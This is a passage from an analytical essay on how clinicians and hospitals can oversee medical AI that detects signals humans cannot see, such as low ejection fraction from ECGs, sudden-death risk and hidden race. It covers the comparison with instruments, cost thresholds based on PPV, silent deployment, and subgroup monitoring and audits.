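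Their example concerns a choice of treatment, and distinguishing a finding from a treatment is useful when doctors cannot see the signal. A second cardiologist cannot see from an ECG whether a heart is weak, but may be very helpful in deciding whether a frail patient would benefit from a scan or heart drugs. A doctor can also reasonably decline to act on a warning without claiming it is wrong.

### The comparison with instruments

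Doctors already rely on instruments for signals they cannot perceive, such as a detector that turns X-rays into a picture or a laboratory test that measures the sodium in a patient's blood. Durán and Jongsma compare medical AI to MRI scanners. Physicians cannot fully explain how a scanner works, but they understand enough to be responsible for its use, including any mistakes it causes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doctors must perceive what they act on. It also suggests what a hospital should expect of a model, such as known error rates, regular checks and clear limits on use.

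The comparison is weaker as a reason to trust the model, because an instrument has a known physical link to what it measures. Laboratories commonly measure sodium with an electrode whose voltage depends on the concentration in the sample. In a Geiger counter, which is Duede's example, radiation frees electrons in a gas, and these free more electrons until the charge is measurable. People can rely on such a link without a full theory of it. Seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without knowing how lenses magnified, and alchemists tested acidity with litmus long before modern chemistry. They had good reason to believe that a physical process connected the instrument to what they were observing.

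Duede argues that a neural network has no such connection, because its output comes from a formula learned from data. That claim needs qualifying for ECGs, because the heart's electrical activity physically causes the trace that the network processes. But the link between weak pumping and the pattern the network uses is unknown, so the network could be relying on a shortcut, which a thermometer cannot do. The pneumonia networks got much of their apparent accuracy by recognising the hospital.

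A model is also harder to recalibrate. A laboratory can run a solution with a known amount of sodium through its analyser every day, but nobody can prepare a heart with a known EF. A hospital could rerun old ECGs from patients whose EF it knows. Because a locked model should give the same answers every time, this would reveal damaged software but not a change in the patients or the ECG machines. To detect such a change, the hospital has to scan new patients.

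How well the comparison to an instrument holds depends on what the model predicts. Ejection fraction (EF) is a physical quantity that exists at the time of the ECG, and familiar signs such as a wide QRS complex explain a good part of the models' accuracy, so a low-EF model is fairly close to an instrument. No instrument can measure a sudden death that may happen next year. At best, a model can detect a present cause, such as scarring in the heart muscle. Self-reported race is a social category, so a model that predicts it is not measuring a quantity in the body.

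### Using a warning only to choose further tests

Duede accepts that a model's opacity does not matter when someone can verify its output independently. Similarly, Obermeyer told Scientific American that doctors need not believe the sudden-death model if they use it to decide whom to test further. Obermeyer would not recommend a defibrillator based only on a high-risk ECG. This answers the sceptical argument well where a good second test exists, because the doctor bases the diagnosis on evidence that does not come from the AI.

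Doctors can remain neutral about a single warning, but a hospital with limited scanning time needs evidence that the patients the model flags are more likely to be ill than the patients whose scans the hospital delays. Without that evidence, it has no reason to prefer the model to choosing patients for further tests at random.

It must also consider the cost of false alarms. Let *B* be the benefit of finding one case and *C* the full cost of testing one person, including any harm, measured in the same units. Testing flagged patients is worthwhile if:

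PPV × *B* > *C*

With the 30.5% PPV from the four-site study, finding a weak heart has to be worth more than about 3.3 scans. With the 11% PPV in the invented screening example, it has to be worth more than nine. Many people would accept either figure for an ultrasound scan, but fewer would for a biopsy. Véliz and colleagues worry that opaque models hide value judgements from doctors and patients. The choice of threshold is one such judgement, and a hospital that knows the PPV can discuss it openly even though the signal remains hidden.

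People the model clears get no further test. Figures from the study's draft suggest that the average annual rate of sudden death in the Swedish sample was about 0.5%. If so, the 2.2% of patients the model flagged, whose rate was 7.0%, accounted for roughly 30% of the deaths, and the other 70% were among patients it did not flag. Each of those patients had a low risk, but there were far more of them.

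For sudden death, it is also unclear which further test would help. Obermeyer suggests the traditional risk markers, mainly EF. But flagged patients with a normal EF died suddenly almost as often as the whole flagged group, so a normal scan should do little to reassure them. If doctors sent these patients home because of a normal scan, they would miss many of the people the model is supposed to find, but treating them anyway would mean relying on the AI. Obermeyer acknowledged to Scientific American that many people who die suddenly had a normal ultrasound or never had one.

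Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved in the study, says in the same article that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to select patients for defibrillators.

### Sex, low EF, heart risk and hidden race

The four positions give different answers for different predictions:

| Prediction | Sceptical argument | Reliability view | Instrument comparison | Further testing |
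|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from a fundus photograph | Fails, because records can settle the question | Well supported, but less so for diseased eyes | Weak, because the link to anatomy is mostly unknown | Possible but unnecessary |
| Low EF from an ECG | Fails for people who have a scan, holds for those who do not | Well supported in hospital patients | Fairly strong | Works for positive results |
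| Heart risk | Holds for a single percentage | Supports a rate for a group of patients | Weak, because the event is in the future | May find treatable disease but cannot confirm the percentage |
| Hidden use of race | Holds for the doctor reading the image | Requires error rates for each racial group | Fails, because race is not a bodily quantity | Can confirm the disease but not the influence of race |

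Low ejection fraction (EF) is the easiest of the medically useful predictions to supervise, because doctors can check it with a scan and the hospital can count the results. For heart risk, the doctor and patient have little to rely on except the model's record in similar people. That record may be enough to decide on a cheap, safe drug, but it is a weak basis for implanting a device.

When a model detects patients' race from a signal in medical images that radiologists cannot see, a radiologist could correctly confirm every positive result and never learn that the model misses more disease in Black patients than in White patients.

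### Overseeing the process instead of each result

If clinicians cannot provide enough oversight one patient at a time, someone has to oversee how a hospital chooses, uses and monitors the software. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that current oversight depends too much on individual clinicians. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) takes a similar position in a policy proposal that divides human oversight into design, clinical, governance and learning "loops".

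A hospital can test the software before any doctor receives a warning. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment as running software on current patients and recording its outputs without showing them to anyone making decisions. The hospital then compares the outputs with what happened to the patients. Within a few months, it could discover that its ECG machines use an incompatible filter setting, or that the software flags far more patients than expected. But the comparison would include only patients who had a scan for reasons unrelated to the software, as in the silent test of EchoNext.

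Once the software is in use, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking how well it ranks patients, whether its probabilities are calibrated, how it performs in subgroups, and how often staff override it. Override rates are hard to interpret when doctors cannot see the signal, because a high rate may mean that the model is making more errors or only that doctors distrust it. The hospital would have to follow up the patients whose warnings doctors dismissed to find out which.

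The hospital would also have to scan a random sample of the people the model cleared. If sensitivity fell from 86% to 60%, as in the earlier invented example, it would expect to find about nine weak hearts per 1,000 cleared people instead of about three. That difference would probably prompt an investigation.

Process oversight could also change what doctors do with each warning. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews an output before anything happens, from a human "on the loop", who reviews actions the software has already started. A hospital could let a low-EF warning book an ultrasound scan automatically and have staff cancel it for patients already being treated for heart failure or too ill to benefit. Doctors in EAGLE did not order the suggested scan for about half the flagged patients, often for practical reasons,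 so automatic booking might find more disease, but it would also cause more unnecessary scans if staff did not have time to cancel them.

No single group is well placed to do all of this. Clinicians can notice a loose electrode, ask about symptoms, and report a patient who becomes ill after a negative result. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect malfunctions at scale. A hospital can link warnings to later scans and turn the software off, but it may have too few patients to compare groups. For example, reliably detecting that the software misses 20% of low-EF cases in one group and 28% in another takes about 440 cases in each group. A service that screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a low EF, would not have enough.

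Developers can combine data from many hospitals, but they have a financial interest in the result. So do some hospitals, including NewYork-Presbyterian, which has a financial interest in the company that markets EchoNext. *Beyond Automation* lists independence as one condition for meaningful supervision of a system, and the same reasoning applies to institutions. A regulator or an outside research group could analyse the combined data if hospitals and companies were required to share it.

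Even well-funded process oversight would miss some problems. Doctors cannot use it to tell whether today's warning is wrong, and it detects a fault only after enough patients have been affected for it to show up in the figures. It can also miss harm to small groups. Abulibdeh warns that oversight by a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Auditors could check for these harms, but the more finely they divide the patients, the fewer cases they have to count in each group. As with the X-ray labels, missing diagnoses in one group can also hide the model's errors there.

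Heart-risk models are especially difficult to monitor. If a hospital has 100 flagged patients whose true annual rate of sudden death is 7%, it should expect seven deaths in a year, but it has about a 7% chance of seeing three or fewer. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half the deaths, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk, and the hospital might switch it off. Running the model without showing doctors its warnings avoids this problem, but it withholds warnings that could save lives. A randomised trial can distinguish overestimated risk from successful treatment. Deaths among flagged patients whose doctors receive no warning show whether the model still predicts risk, and comparing them with deaths among flagged patients whose doctors are warned shows whether the warnings help.
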